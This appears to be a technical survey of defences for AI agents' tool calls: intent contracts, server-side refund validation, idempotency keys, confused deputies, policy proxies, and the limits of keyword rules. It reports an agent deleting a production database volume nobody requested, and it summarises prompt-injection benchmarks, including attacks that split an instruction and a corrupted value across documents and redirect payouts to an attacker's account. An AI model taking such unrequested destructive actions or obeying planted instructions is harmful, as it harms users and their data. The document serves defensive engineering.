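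IF-Hardened blocked all 50 calls that the provenance-only check had allowed, and it ran all 50 proper tasks in the same test. It needed the directory of phrases to run all the tasks. A stricter check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, blocked 16 of them because the user had referred to a person or service by another name. But someone has to maintain the directory. In a separate test of database and service addresses, IF-Hardened ran only 14 of 30 proper requests, and asking the user about the unresolved ones raised this to 28.

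The word-for-word rule in step 4 is also a weakness. If a user asks an agent to save a summary of `notes.txt` in `summary.txt`, a call that overwrites `notes.txt` passes the check because the request contains that path. A developer could avoid this by recording what each value in the request is for.

In the main benchmark of 200 attacks, IF-Hardened allowed none of the 134 that altered an authority-bearing argument. It allowed 24 of the other 66, all of which altered content such as the subject of an e-mail. Comparing recipients does not, for example, stop an agent from sending a fraudulent message to the right manager.

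### The live test and its supplied labels

Most of these results come from prepared calls. Ameur and colleagues also ran a live test in which a July 2024 version of `gpt-4o-mini` read the request and some documents and generated the calls itself. In 110 tasks, the documents contained a corrupted value and text meant to make the model use it. Another 50 tasks had no attack.

The model generated a corrupted call in 17 of the 110 attacked tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. The 95% confidence interval for the share blocked is 81.6% to 100%. Sixteen of the 17 calls came from one style of attack, which split the instruction and the value between two documents. In the other 93 attacked tasks, the model did not use the corrupted value, so they provide no evidence about whether IntentFlow would have caught it. IntentFlow ran 48 of the 50 ordinary tasks, all of which were e-mail requests.

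The test used IF-Confirm. The scoring counted a question to the user as a block in an attacked task and as a success in an ordinary task, which assumes that the user always answers correctly.

A larger limitation is that the benchmark supplied the intent contracts. In the live test, IntentFlow received a contract that already identified "my manager" as manager@company.com, so it did not have to work out the address itself. The benchmark also labelled the documents an attacker had planted. The test therefore shows that IntentFlow can compare a call with a correct statement of the user's intent, but not how often a model would write that statement correctly.

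An incorrect contract can cause both kinds of error. If the contract names the legal team instead of the manager, the check blocks a proper e-mail to the manager and allows a mistaken one to the legal team. Two of the benchmark's supplied contracts accidentally listed the attacker's address for a service. A simpler check that relied on the contracts alone allowed both attacks, while IntentFlow blocked them because it also looked up the service in a separate registry.

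The agent and the model that writes the contract may also misread a request in the same way, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the value is right. The risk is highest when the request is ambiguous, which is also when a comparison is most needed.

Ameur and colleagues tested inferred contracts on 400 prepared tasks, and no decision changed. They caution that the tasks were too easy to test the inference, and they do not report its accuracy for each field. When a developer has not supplied the table of authority-bearing arguments, their method infers which arguments are authority-bearing. It missed 25.9% of them in a sample from other tools.

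ToolFence provides some evidence that inference can work. A separate model reads only the user's request and the approved descriptions of the tools, so a planted document cannot influence the rules it writes. Li and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. With Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. These figures cover planted instructions, so they don't show how often ToolFence would catch an agent that confused two colleagues without being attacked.

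A developer can also ask a model directly, without a contract, whether a call fits the request. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a model to classify the tool and its input as aligned or misaligned with the user's prompt. The policy denies the call if the model's answer is unreadable. How useful this kind of check is depends on how often the model misjudges calls.

### Write the contract before the task starts

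*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes between using a model to infer what a user wants and letting people state it through policies, approvals and settings. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) takes the second approach with a policy language of the same name. The application installs a task contract before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change it.

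A permission in the contract specifies an action α, a set of resources R that the action may affect, the permitted argument names K, any constraints χ on their values, and a quota. A resource might be an e-mail address or an object to delete. For a proposed action α′ on resource r with arguments x, the permission matches when

α′ = α, r ∈ R, keys(x) ⊆ K and χ(x) is true

and some of the quota remains. Every action needs a matching permission in two lists, one for the user and one for the application.

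Shivakumar and colleagues use the example of sending Alice the public part of a private report, once. Her address may be unknown when the task starts, so the contract contains a placeholder and names the one directory lookup that can fill it. The recipient in the agent's call must then match the stored address exactly. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra cancels the placeholder for the rest of the task.

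Agenra deducts from the quota before the e-mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This prevents a second e-mail when the first one went out but the confirmation was lost, but the agent also can't retry after a real failure without a new permission.

The shop's refunds suit this approach because they all follow the same pattern. The customer could select an order on the support form, and the application could then install a contract for one refund on that order, up to the price of the damaged item. A call for order 1028 would fail, and so would a second refund on order 1082. An office assistant that receives a different request every few minutes is harder to cover, because someone would have to foresee each kind of task.

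When permissions can run out, widening one can unexpectedly block an action that the contract used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete A and B once each, and the contract lists the permission for B first. A developer widens that permission to cover either object. When the agent deletes A, Agenra uses the first permission that matches, which is now the widened one. Only the permission for A remains, so the agent can delete A again but can no longer delete B. Agenra includes a tool that tests whether a revision preserves the old workflows. Among 51 revisions written for the study, the tool approved all 21 that preserved them and none of the other 30. A revision that preserves every old workflow may still allow new harmful ones, so a developer has to test for those too.

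Shivakumar and colleagues also tried to make live agents send the unedited private report. Without a guard, an agent using a Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one using a Hermes model sent it in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither agent sent it, and a simpler handwritten guard did equally well. The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. With or without a guard, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and the Hermes agent only 10. In separate trials on GitHub tasks with three configurations of newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show a benefit from using one.

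Agenra cannot enforce a requirement that nobody included in the contract, a limit that applies to any contract written in advance. The first version of the report contract required the text of the e-mail to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When the team replayed the calls from the trials, five with the wrong text passed, although the handwritten guard rejected them. A new rule about the origin of the text fixed this.

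### Return the reason with the denial

An agent that learns why a check denied its call can often correct the call. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guardian Agent Bench* using GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, e-mail and finance. They ran six models in three agent frameworks and sorted the mistakes in the agents' tool calls into five categories. The ranges below cover the 18 combinations of model and framework.

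| Failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | Creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts | 36–57% |
| Repeating a call | Calling the same unsuitable tool again and again | 20–32% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | Looking for free time when the task is to check for conflicts | 13–25% |
| Invalid or missing arguments | Writing a date in the wrong format | 5–17% |
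| Wrong order of calls | Cancelling an order before checking that it is eligible | 1–4% |

Invalid arguments would include wrong order numbers, badly formatted dates and empty fields, so wrong targets can be only part of that 5% to 17%. Missing calls are much more common. In Lin and colleagues' tests, agents also often acted before finishing their lookups.

Naik and colleagues then added three checks before each call. One examines the arguments, another looks for a required call the agent skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. Each check receives the conversation as well as the proposed call. If a check finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation, such as a note that `user_id` is missing, and can revise its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

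Without the checks, the agent using Claude Opus 4.5 in the LlamaIndex framework passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. The checks turned 30 of the failures into successes and 2 of the successes into failures, which raised the pass rate from 74% to 79%. That is a useful gain, but four out of five of the original failures remained. The study does not break down the 30 new successes by category, so we can't tell how many wrong targets the argument check corrected.

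All three checks run on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Naik and colleagues describe them as rule-based. The same model generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour checks that apply the same standard of correctness. Its grades matched those of human graders in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the team works at Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks, though not the one used in this comparison.

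In a controlled test, StateMirror's warnings also helped agents fix 95 of 100 faulty calls. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a nonexistent name with another nonexistent name. With order numbers, the replacement could be worse than the original. An agent told that order 1802 does not exist might next try 1028, a real order that the user did not ask about, and an existence check would pass it. The warning should therefore tell the agent to check the customer's records, and the check should compare the new number with the user's original request.

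### "Refund my last order"

Suppose a customer placed two orders on 3 October: number 1107 for a $35 kettle and number 1108 for a $60 toaster. The customer writes, "Refund my last order." The agent looks up the account and generates a call to refund order 1108.

Both orders exist, and both numbers come from the shop's records under the customer's account. The third question has no clear answer. If the shop stores the time of each order, a program can confirm that 1108 came later. But the customer may have meant the order that arrived last, or may have placed both orders in one sitting and now remember only the kettle.

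None of the systems above can determine which order the user meant. IntentFlow could convert "last order" into the order with the latest time, and would then enforce that guess strictly. A ToolFence rule that takes the order number from the account lookup could accept either order. An Agenra contract needs a lookup that returns one order, so whoever writes the contract would have to choose between them in advance. A model judge could correctly find 1108 reasonable, but it could also have found 1107 reasonable if the agent had chosen that.

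The agent should look for more evidence before asking the customer. If the shop has already refunded the toaster, only the kettle remains, and if the customer wrote earlier that the toaster would not heat, the agent doesn't need to ask. If two eligible orders remain and nothing in the conversation shows which one the customer means, the agent has to ask, "Do you mean the kettle for $35 or the toaster for $60?" Offering both is better than asking "Shall I refund order 1108?", because a customer who doesn't know the order numbers might just say yes.

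Two of the benchmarks treat asking the user as the right response to ambiguity. In some GuardianAgentBench scenarios, a lookup returns several plausible matches, and the correct sequence of calls stops there so the agent can ask the user. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, counts it as unsafe to treat an ambiguous reference as permission to act.

Asking every time would make the agent tiresome to use. If p is the probability that the best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

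p × L > c

If a refund has a 20% chance of being a mistake and reversing it would cost $15, the expected loss is $3, probably more than the cost of asking one short question. For a deletion that nobody can reverse, even a small chance of error justifies asking.

### Show the resolved target in the confirmation

A confirmation can catch a wrong target only if the person can recognize the target, and a bare identifier like the one in the PocketOS call doesn't help them do that. The check should look up the identifier and show what it refers to. The table shows this for two calls, with invented details.

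| | Refund | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the call | 1108 | `3d2c42fb…` |
| Resolved name | Toaster, ordered by Dana Reyes on 3 October | `bookings-db`, used by the reservations service |
| Environment | Live payments | Production |
| Amount | $60, the full price | One volume and all its backups |

Ordinary code should fetch these details from the system that holds the record. If the agent writes the description, an agent that has mistaken a volume for a staging volume can repeat the mistake there. When a volume exists in both environments, the screen should list both environments.

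The right person also has to review the refund. Only the customer knows which order "my last order" meant, so an employee who approves the refund can verify the name and the amount but not the choice of order. But the customer should not decide whether the shop owes $60.

People may approve a wrong target even when the screen is clear. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and that frequent prompts lead to fatigue. Ameur and colleagues tested IF-Confirm on 50 wrong values from trusted material, and it referred 40 to the user and blocked the other 10. They report that none of the 50 succeeded, but 10 would have if users had wrongly approved one in four of the referred values. Nobody in that study answered a real prompt, and the team lists human confirmation as future work. Until there is better evidence, developers should reserve confirmations for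 calls that the check cannot resolve and for actions that are hard to reverse.

The approval should also apply to only one call. Agenra can tie a permit to the exact operation and arguments that a reviewer approved, and it uses up the permit before the tool runs. If the agent then changes the toaster's refund from $60 to $90, or tries to send the same refund twice, it needs a new approval.

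## Validate the action again in the system that carries it out

Even after outside checks and approvals, a refund still has to go through the payment system, which holds records that an outside check usually lacks. Suppose a customer paid €80 for order 2051 and has already received €30 back for one item. The agent requests another refund of €60. A pre-execution check with a €100 limit allows the request, which would bring the total refunded to €90 on an €80 order. The payment system can reject it because its records show that only €50 is left to refund.

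The payment system can also look up who placed the order, whether it can still be refunded, and what the logged-in user is allowed to do. A developer could copy these facts to an outside check, but another refund might go through between the check and the payment. The payment system can prevent this by reading the balance and changing it in a single step. Refund requests from the agent's tool, a shell command, an employee's screen and every other source all reach the payment system, so one rule there covers them all.

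*AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, divides validation among three layers. A schema constrains what the model can generate, the tool's code checks the arguments before acting on them, and a policy at the gateway enforces business rules such as a maximum amount. The guidance assigns constraints that depend on external state to the tool's code. A company can change a business rule at the gateway without redeploying the tool.

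### The confused deputy

A server can check a user's rights only if it can identify the user behind the call. Many agents call a server with their own credentials, which often carry more rights than the user has. An agent that uses those extra rights on the user's behalf is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who is not entitled to it.

The classic example, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, is a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file in that directory. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to change.

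The paper also gives a formal definition. Let (o, r) be the right to perform operation r on object o. A deputy D is confused by a user U when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), and D performs r on o as a consequence of U's request

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries anyway.

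The database can prevent this by requiring both the employee and the agent to have permission for the action. It must get the employee's identity from the login system, not from the call's arguments, because the model writes those arguments and could put anyone's name there.

Checking the user's rights is not enough when the instruction comes from someone else. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service authenticates it and pays. The service has no record that the instruction came from the person who wrote the message, who had no right to the company's money. A check of the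 user's rights could also have passed, because the user may well be allowed to pay invoices. A credential that only permitted reading would have stopped the payment.

The PocketOS deletion was not a confused deputy case in this strict sense, because Jer Crane had the right to delete his company's volume, though he hadn't asked for the deletion. A legal commentary on Mondaq wrongly calls the deletion command "unauthenticated". According to Abdelwahab, Railway authenticated the request and treated it like any other.

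### What ScopeGate checks

Agent frameworks may not fill this gap. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines the tools an agent can call, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a call with particular argument values may run. The study examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them provided capability gating, but none had a default mechanism that checked argument values against a policy and failed closed.

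The audit shows that these packages have no such check on the agent's side by default. Developers can add one, and LangChain offers an optional step for human approval. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, so it does not show that Stripe would carry out an unauthorized payment.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in a simulated shop, using a scripted call in place of a manipulated model's output. The call was written to change the shop's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a five-stage check, which denied it.

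1. **Scope.** ScopeGate denies any call to a tool that the policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value from its allowlist. The attacker's account failed here.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling. An early version only tested whether the amount was too high, and it let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because comparing NaN with a ceiling always gives "false".
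4. **Idempotency.** Some actions must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request. Trusted code has to supply the key. ScopeGate only tests that there is one, so the payment system still has to remember which keys it has seen.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every stage, and denies it if an error occurs.

In tests, ScopeGate denied all 48 handwritten attacks. It also denied all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each denial and could try again. It allowed all 10 proper calls, but ten is too few to show that it rarely denies proper calls. A check that wrongly denied a quarter of them would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

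The attack results mainly confirm that the allowlists and limits work as written. This matters because models do attempt unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of attacks on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading models.

ScopeGate runs close to the tools, but it is still an outside check. Its policy must stay fixed during a conversation so that an attacker cannot change it, but the refundable balance changes with every refund. With a ceiling of €100, ScopeGate would allow the €60 refund on order 2051.

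### A refund that the payment system checks

The following pseudocode shows how the payment system could handle the refund. `user` comes from the login session and `key` is the idempotency key.

```
refund(user, order_id, amount, key):
    begin transaction
        order = read order_id and lock it
        if order is missing or order.customer ≠ user:
            reject "order not found"

        earlier = find this user's refund with this key
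        if earlier exists:
            if it has the same order and amount: return its result
            otherwise: reject "key already used"

        if amount ≤ 0 or amount > order.paid − order.refunded:
            reject "amount exceeds the remaining balance"

        order.refunded = order.refunded + amount
        save the refund and its key, marked "pending"
    commit
    send the payment to the bank with the same key
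```

A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. The lock makes any other refund on the same order wait until the transaction ends. In each row of the table below, order 2051 starts with €80 paid and €30 refunded.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €60 on order 2051 | Rejected | Only 80 − 30 = €50 remains |
| €50 on order 3377 | Rejected | The order belongs to another customer |
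| Two refunds of €50 on order 2051 at once, with different keys | One accepted | The second waits for the lock, then finds a balance of zero |
| The same €50 refund sent twice with one key | Paid once | The second request returns the first one's result |
| €50 on order 2064 | Accepted | The same customer paid €70 for it and has had no refund |

Without the lock, both simultaneous requests could read a balance of €50 before either changed it. Both would pass, and the customer would have received €130 for an €80 order.

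The server needs the key as well as the lock. Suppose the customer is owed €20, the server pays it, and the reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. The balance is now €30, so a second €20 refund passes the balance test, and only the key shows that it is a repeat. The bank also needs the key, because the shop's server might crash after sending a payment and send it again when it restarts.

The last row is another example of the wrong-target problem. If the customer wanted a refund on order 2051, refunding order 2064 is a mistake, but nothing in the shop's records shows this because order 2064 has the right owner and enough money left to refund.

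### Tie the key to the user's decision

An idempotency key fails if the agent's software creates a new one for every call, because a retry then looks like a new request. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeat a call in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made each outcome uncertain. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time.

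| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

These figures show that a payment tool has to expect retries. They don't measure how often agents repeat calls in ordinary use, because every run had an uncertain outcome.

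Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, a system that keeps one permanent record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call runs, and to "committed" when the tool returns a receipt. CapLease derives the idempotency key from the record, so a retry gets the same key even if the agent has restarted. In the tests, it prevented every duplicate and added an average of 0.92 milliseconds. A plain ledger on the server with the same records did equally well, so a developer doesn't need CapLease's format. However, duplicates occurred when the receiving service ignored the keys.

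The shop should therefore create the key when the customer confirms the refund. If the customer later asks for another €20 for a different item, that is a new decision and gets a new key. The shop also has to recognize the same action when the agent writes it differently, for example as `20` and `20.00`. Before Xu and colleagues added rules for each tool, 13.9% of equivalent calls went unrecognized, compared with 0.9% afterward.

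### Enforce the rules in front of someone else's system

A company can add a balance check to its own payment system, but it cannot change the code of a service it rents. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, consider an agent assigned to summarize the issues from one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The service accepts a request for any of them, because it checks the credential and has no information about the task.

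One solution, out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), puts a proxy between the agent and the service. The agent cannot bypass the proxy or change its policy. The proxy gets the agent's identity from the platform and translates each call into an action, a resource and a set of fields. It can then deny the call, hold it for approval, or narrow it, for example by adding a condition that limits a search to one project. When the service replies, the proxy can remove records or fields before the agent receives them.

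Two policies determine the result. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do, and an agent policy can only reduce it. Let T(S) be the exchanges that the owner policy permits, T(S, A) those that remain after the agent policy, and T(C) those that the credential permits. Any exchange t that takes place must satisfy

t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(S, A), where T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

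A developer who writes a careless agent policy therefore cannot give the agent more than the data's owner allowed.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with four models and simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used business systems. In the main comparison, every agent had the same six data-handling rules in its prompt. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. The failure rate was 57.6% without OBPE and 0.2% with it. The improvement falls to 41.2 percentage points when each group of related tasks is given equal weight.

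Most of these failures exposed data. Forbidden changes, which are closer to the refund problem, fell from 5.5% of runs to none. The prompt rules alone had made little difference, lowering the rate of forbidden changes from 8.1% to 5.5%.

OBPE also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. On the 54 tasks where OBPE narrowed the exchange but let it proceed, agents fulfilled 71.7%. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, which is too few to show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work. The team works at Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version in production. The published results cover only the simplified version.

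### Send an expected name or version

A server can catch some wrong targets if the call contains a second description of the target. For example, the server could require a deletion call to include the volume's identifier, expected name and expected environment, and reject the call if they didn't match its records. If Railway had required the PocketOS agent to state the expected environment, and the agent had written "staging", Railway could have refused to delete a volume that belonged only to production.

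The same idea can catch the refund on order 2064. If the customer complained about a kettle, the call could include `expected_item: kettle`, and the server would reject an order that contained only a lamp. The expected value should come from the customer's request, because an agent that opens the wrong order and copies the item's name from it will send an order number and an item that match. Every caller has to supply the extra argument, and the check will raise some false alarms when the customer's word for an item differs from the shop's.

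A version number prevents an agent from acting on old information. The server increases the number whenever a record changes, and the agent includes the number it read in its call. If the record's number has changed since then, the server rejects the call and the agent has to read the record again. This also blocks proper calls when someone has changed an irrelevant field, such as a delivery note.

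A matching version doesn't show that an approval is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares to release software and then loses its only approval. The software hasn't changed, so the version check passes. In tests with three leading models, a service that checked only the software let through all 12 releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while a service that also checked the approval in the same operation let through none.

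### Preview the action, then commit exactly that

A server can split a risky action into two calls. The first returns a token and a description of what the action would do, and the second sends the token back to carry it out.

```
preview_refund(order 2064, €50)
    → "Refund €50 for the desk lamp in order 2064", token T
commit(T)
```

The server stores the whole action under the token, including the user, the order and the amount. `commit` accepts only the token, so the agent can't show a reviewer one refund and execute another. When `commit` is called, the server should check ownership and the balance again, then invalidate the token. Tokens should also expire soon after they are issued.

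Validating the action again at execution addresses a fault that has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had not covered, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In one case, a person approved the command shown on the screen, and the product ran it with arguments that the screen had left out. The collection includes only advisories that involved an approval problem, so it does not show how common the fault is.

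The stored action has to be complete. OBPE's published prototype can hold a call for approval, but it saves the call without its query parameters or headers and does not resume it afterwards. Millstone and colleagues say the production version resumes only the exact call the reviewer approved.

Previews add a second call and require the server to store pending actions. They also help little if nobody compares the description with the request. An agent that commits its own previews gets one more chance to notice a mistake, but may continue anyway.

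### The 2017 S3 outage and minimum-capacity rules

People also send well-formed commands with the wrong values, and a large outage at Amazon shows how a server rule can help. Many websites and other AWS services depend on S3, AWS's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes the outage in its Northern Virginia region on 28 February 2017.

At 9:37 a.m., an employee investigating a slow billing system followed an established procedure and ran a command to remove a small number of servers. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed a larger set. Some of those servers supported the index that records where every stored object is, and others supported the system that allocates new storage. Both systems needed a full restart, and S3 did not operate normally again until 1:54 p.m., more than four hours later.

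The employee was authorized to run the command and the procedure was the right one, so a check of the user's rights would have passed it. AWS made two changes to the tool. It now removes servers more slowly, and it refuses a removal that would take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. For each subsystem, the second rule requires

servers running − servers to be removed ≥ minimum

The rule doesn't detect typing errors, so an employee can still remove the wrong ten servers if enough others remain, but the service should keep working. AWS says the changes will prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event. It also began auditing its other tools for the same weakness.

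An agent's tools can enforce similar minimums, such as a rule that nobody may delete the last working copy of a database. Such limits make operations somewhat less flexible, because a team that wants to shut down a whole system needs an exception, and removing servers slowly is a disadvantage when they are faulty. Someone also has to update the minimum as the system grows. AWS had not fully restarted these subsystems in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected.

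The outage also kept AWS staff from updating the status of individual services on the public status page for the first two hours, because the page's administration console depended on S3. Recovery tools should not depend on the system they are meant to restore.

### What Railway changed after the PocketOS deletion

Railway's dashboard already had a safer way to delete a volume when the PocketOS agent sent its command. Abdelwahab describes it in an article written before the incident. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and complete two-factor authentication if it is switched on. Railway then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and e-mails the administrators, so there is time for someone to cancel it.

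The API, which programs and agents were more likely to use than the dashboard, did not have this delay. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost a volume. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

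The code in Abdelwahab's article has a related weakness. One function deletes a volume immediately if the request for a delay, or the user or change identifier, is missing. A safer function would delay by default and require an explicit, separately authorized request for immediate deletion.

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups too. Abdelwahab promised to review the page where customers create tokens again.

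The 48-hour delay makes a deletion reversible but doesn't prevent the outage. According to the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is frozen until an administrator follows a restoration link sent by e-mail. PocketOS's service would still have been down until someone did that. If an agent deleted a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody read the e-mail before Sunday evening, the 48 hours would be over.

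The delay has also caused problems for customers who wanted a volume deleted. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not install a new copy of a service because the old volume still counted against the account's limit and could not be deleted sooner. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer tried five times to find out why a volume was still there, because the API reported success and the dashboard did not show the pending deletion. An agent could get stuck making the same repeated attempts, so the server should reply that it has scheduled the deletion and give the date.

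Delayed deletion cannot reverse a payment or an e-mail that has already been sent, although a server can hold either one for a few minutes before sending it. Delayed deletion can also conflict with a customer's request to erase personal data immediately.

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do. Railway recommends that users connect an agent by logging in through a browser and selecting the projects it may reach, which leaves no long-lived token on the computer. The agent can still choose the wrong project among those selected, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Narrow credentials also take work to create and replace. When one lacks a permission that a task needs, the task stops, and someone in a hurry may give the agent a broader credential.

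A separate backup is the last protection. It needs separate permissions as well as a separate location, because a copy in another country doesn't help if the agent's credential can delete it. The company pays for extra storage and regular restore tests, and it still loses whatever changed after the last backup. With daily backups, that could be almost a day of bookings.

### Server rules can be wrong too

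A rule enforced on the server can still be wrong. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) analysed publicly available MCP servers and found that many reuse an existing authorization without checking which caller is now using it, so one caller can act with rights that another obtained. The study relied mainly on reading the servers' code, with some controlled local tests, so it measures how widespread the flaw is but not how often anyone exploits it.

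A correct program can also enforce a wrong description. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled data-changing tools as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 unsafe test cases got through. When they left out the organization's policy instead, only 141 got through, so some setup mistakes matter far more than others. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in OBPE, which will enforce an owner's policy even if it permits too much.

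For these reasons, server rules should be tested, but they are still worth having. Suppose the outside check and the server each miss 10% of excessive refunds. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same refunds because a developer copied the same mistaken limit into each, 10% still get through. The server's balance test is valuable because it uses the record of what the shop has already refunded, which the outside check does not use.

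The objection about the user's purpose is harder to answer. No rule about ownership or balances will reject €50 for order 2064, because a customer could legitimately ask for that. To reject it, the server needs a record of what the customer asked for, such as an expected item or the task contract that the shop creates from its support form.

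## Restrict commands whose effect the text does not show

The payment system can check a refund because `refund_payment` has a few arguments with fixed meanings. Many agents also have general-purpose tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a Python interpreter, or a connection that accepts any database query. The only important argument to each of these tools is a piece of text, and its effect depends on how the tool interprets it.

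Suppose the shop keeps sales reports in a folder called `/exports`, and an employee asks the agent to delete the draft reports from 2025. The agent has a shell, in which `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything inside it. A developer has added a keyword rule that blocks any command containing `rm -r`. The agent might generate any of these four commands:

| Command | What it deletes | Keyword rule |
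|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /exports/drafts/2025` | The 2025 drafts, as requested | Blocks it |
| `rm -r /exports` | Every report, including the final ones | Blocks it |
| `rm -r /exports/drafts/2026` | This year's drafts | Blocks it |
| `./cleanup.sh` | Whatever the script in that file deletes | Allows it |

The rule blocks the proper command but allows the only one whose text doesn't show what it deletes. A narrower rule could be worse, since Sigdel and Baral's sample pattern for catching deletion of the root directory would allow all four commands.

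### Why keyword rules miss commands

A keyword rule checks the text the agent wrote, but the shell changes that text before acting on it. The shell replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into lists of file names, runs inner commands and inserts their output, and then looks up which program each command name refers to. Programming languages and databases have similar steps.

Let K(x) be the rule's decision on a text x, and let Eff(S, x) again be the effect of x in state S. The rule goes wrong in two ways.

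- **Different texts can have the same effect.** A folder might disappear because of a delete command, a few lines of Python, or a build tool that clears out old files. There is no end to the texts that would delete it, and the rule has a finite number of patterns.
- **The same text can have different effects.** `./cleanup.sh` does something new as soon as a colleague edits the file. K depends only on x, so the rule gives the same decision before and after the edit, even if Eff(S, x) has gone from harmless to harmful.

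In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) compared the open-source tool of that name, which checks agents' tool calls, with a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous operations. On a set of 300 actions, the list raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the actions Yang had labelled for blocking. On a second set of 630, it missed 85.2% of such actions.

The first set contains few disguised commands, so most of those misses were undisguised dangerous actions that matched nothing on the list. Yang included the list as a simple baseline, and a longer list does much better.

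### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more sophisticated check could try to work out what code will do before it runs. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what such a check can do. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

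"Deletes the customer database" is a property of this kind, and a short argument shows why no checker can always detect it. Take any program Q that has no access to the database, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run Q.
2. Delete the database.

The new program deletes the database only if Q finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program Q ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

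Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. A check can still catch every harmful program, but only if it also blocks some safe ones. A developer can therefore dismiss any claim that a scanner catches every harmful script without ever blocking a safe one.

The theorem also does not apply to every language. A check can fully analyse a command made of a few plain words if it knows what the named program does. Nor does the theorem prevent an operating system from refusing a deletion when a program attempts it, because that requires no prediction. (Strictly, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but examining all their possible states would take far too long.)

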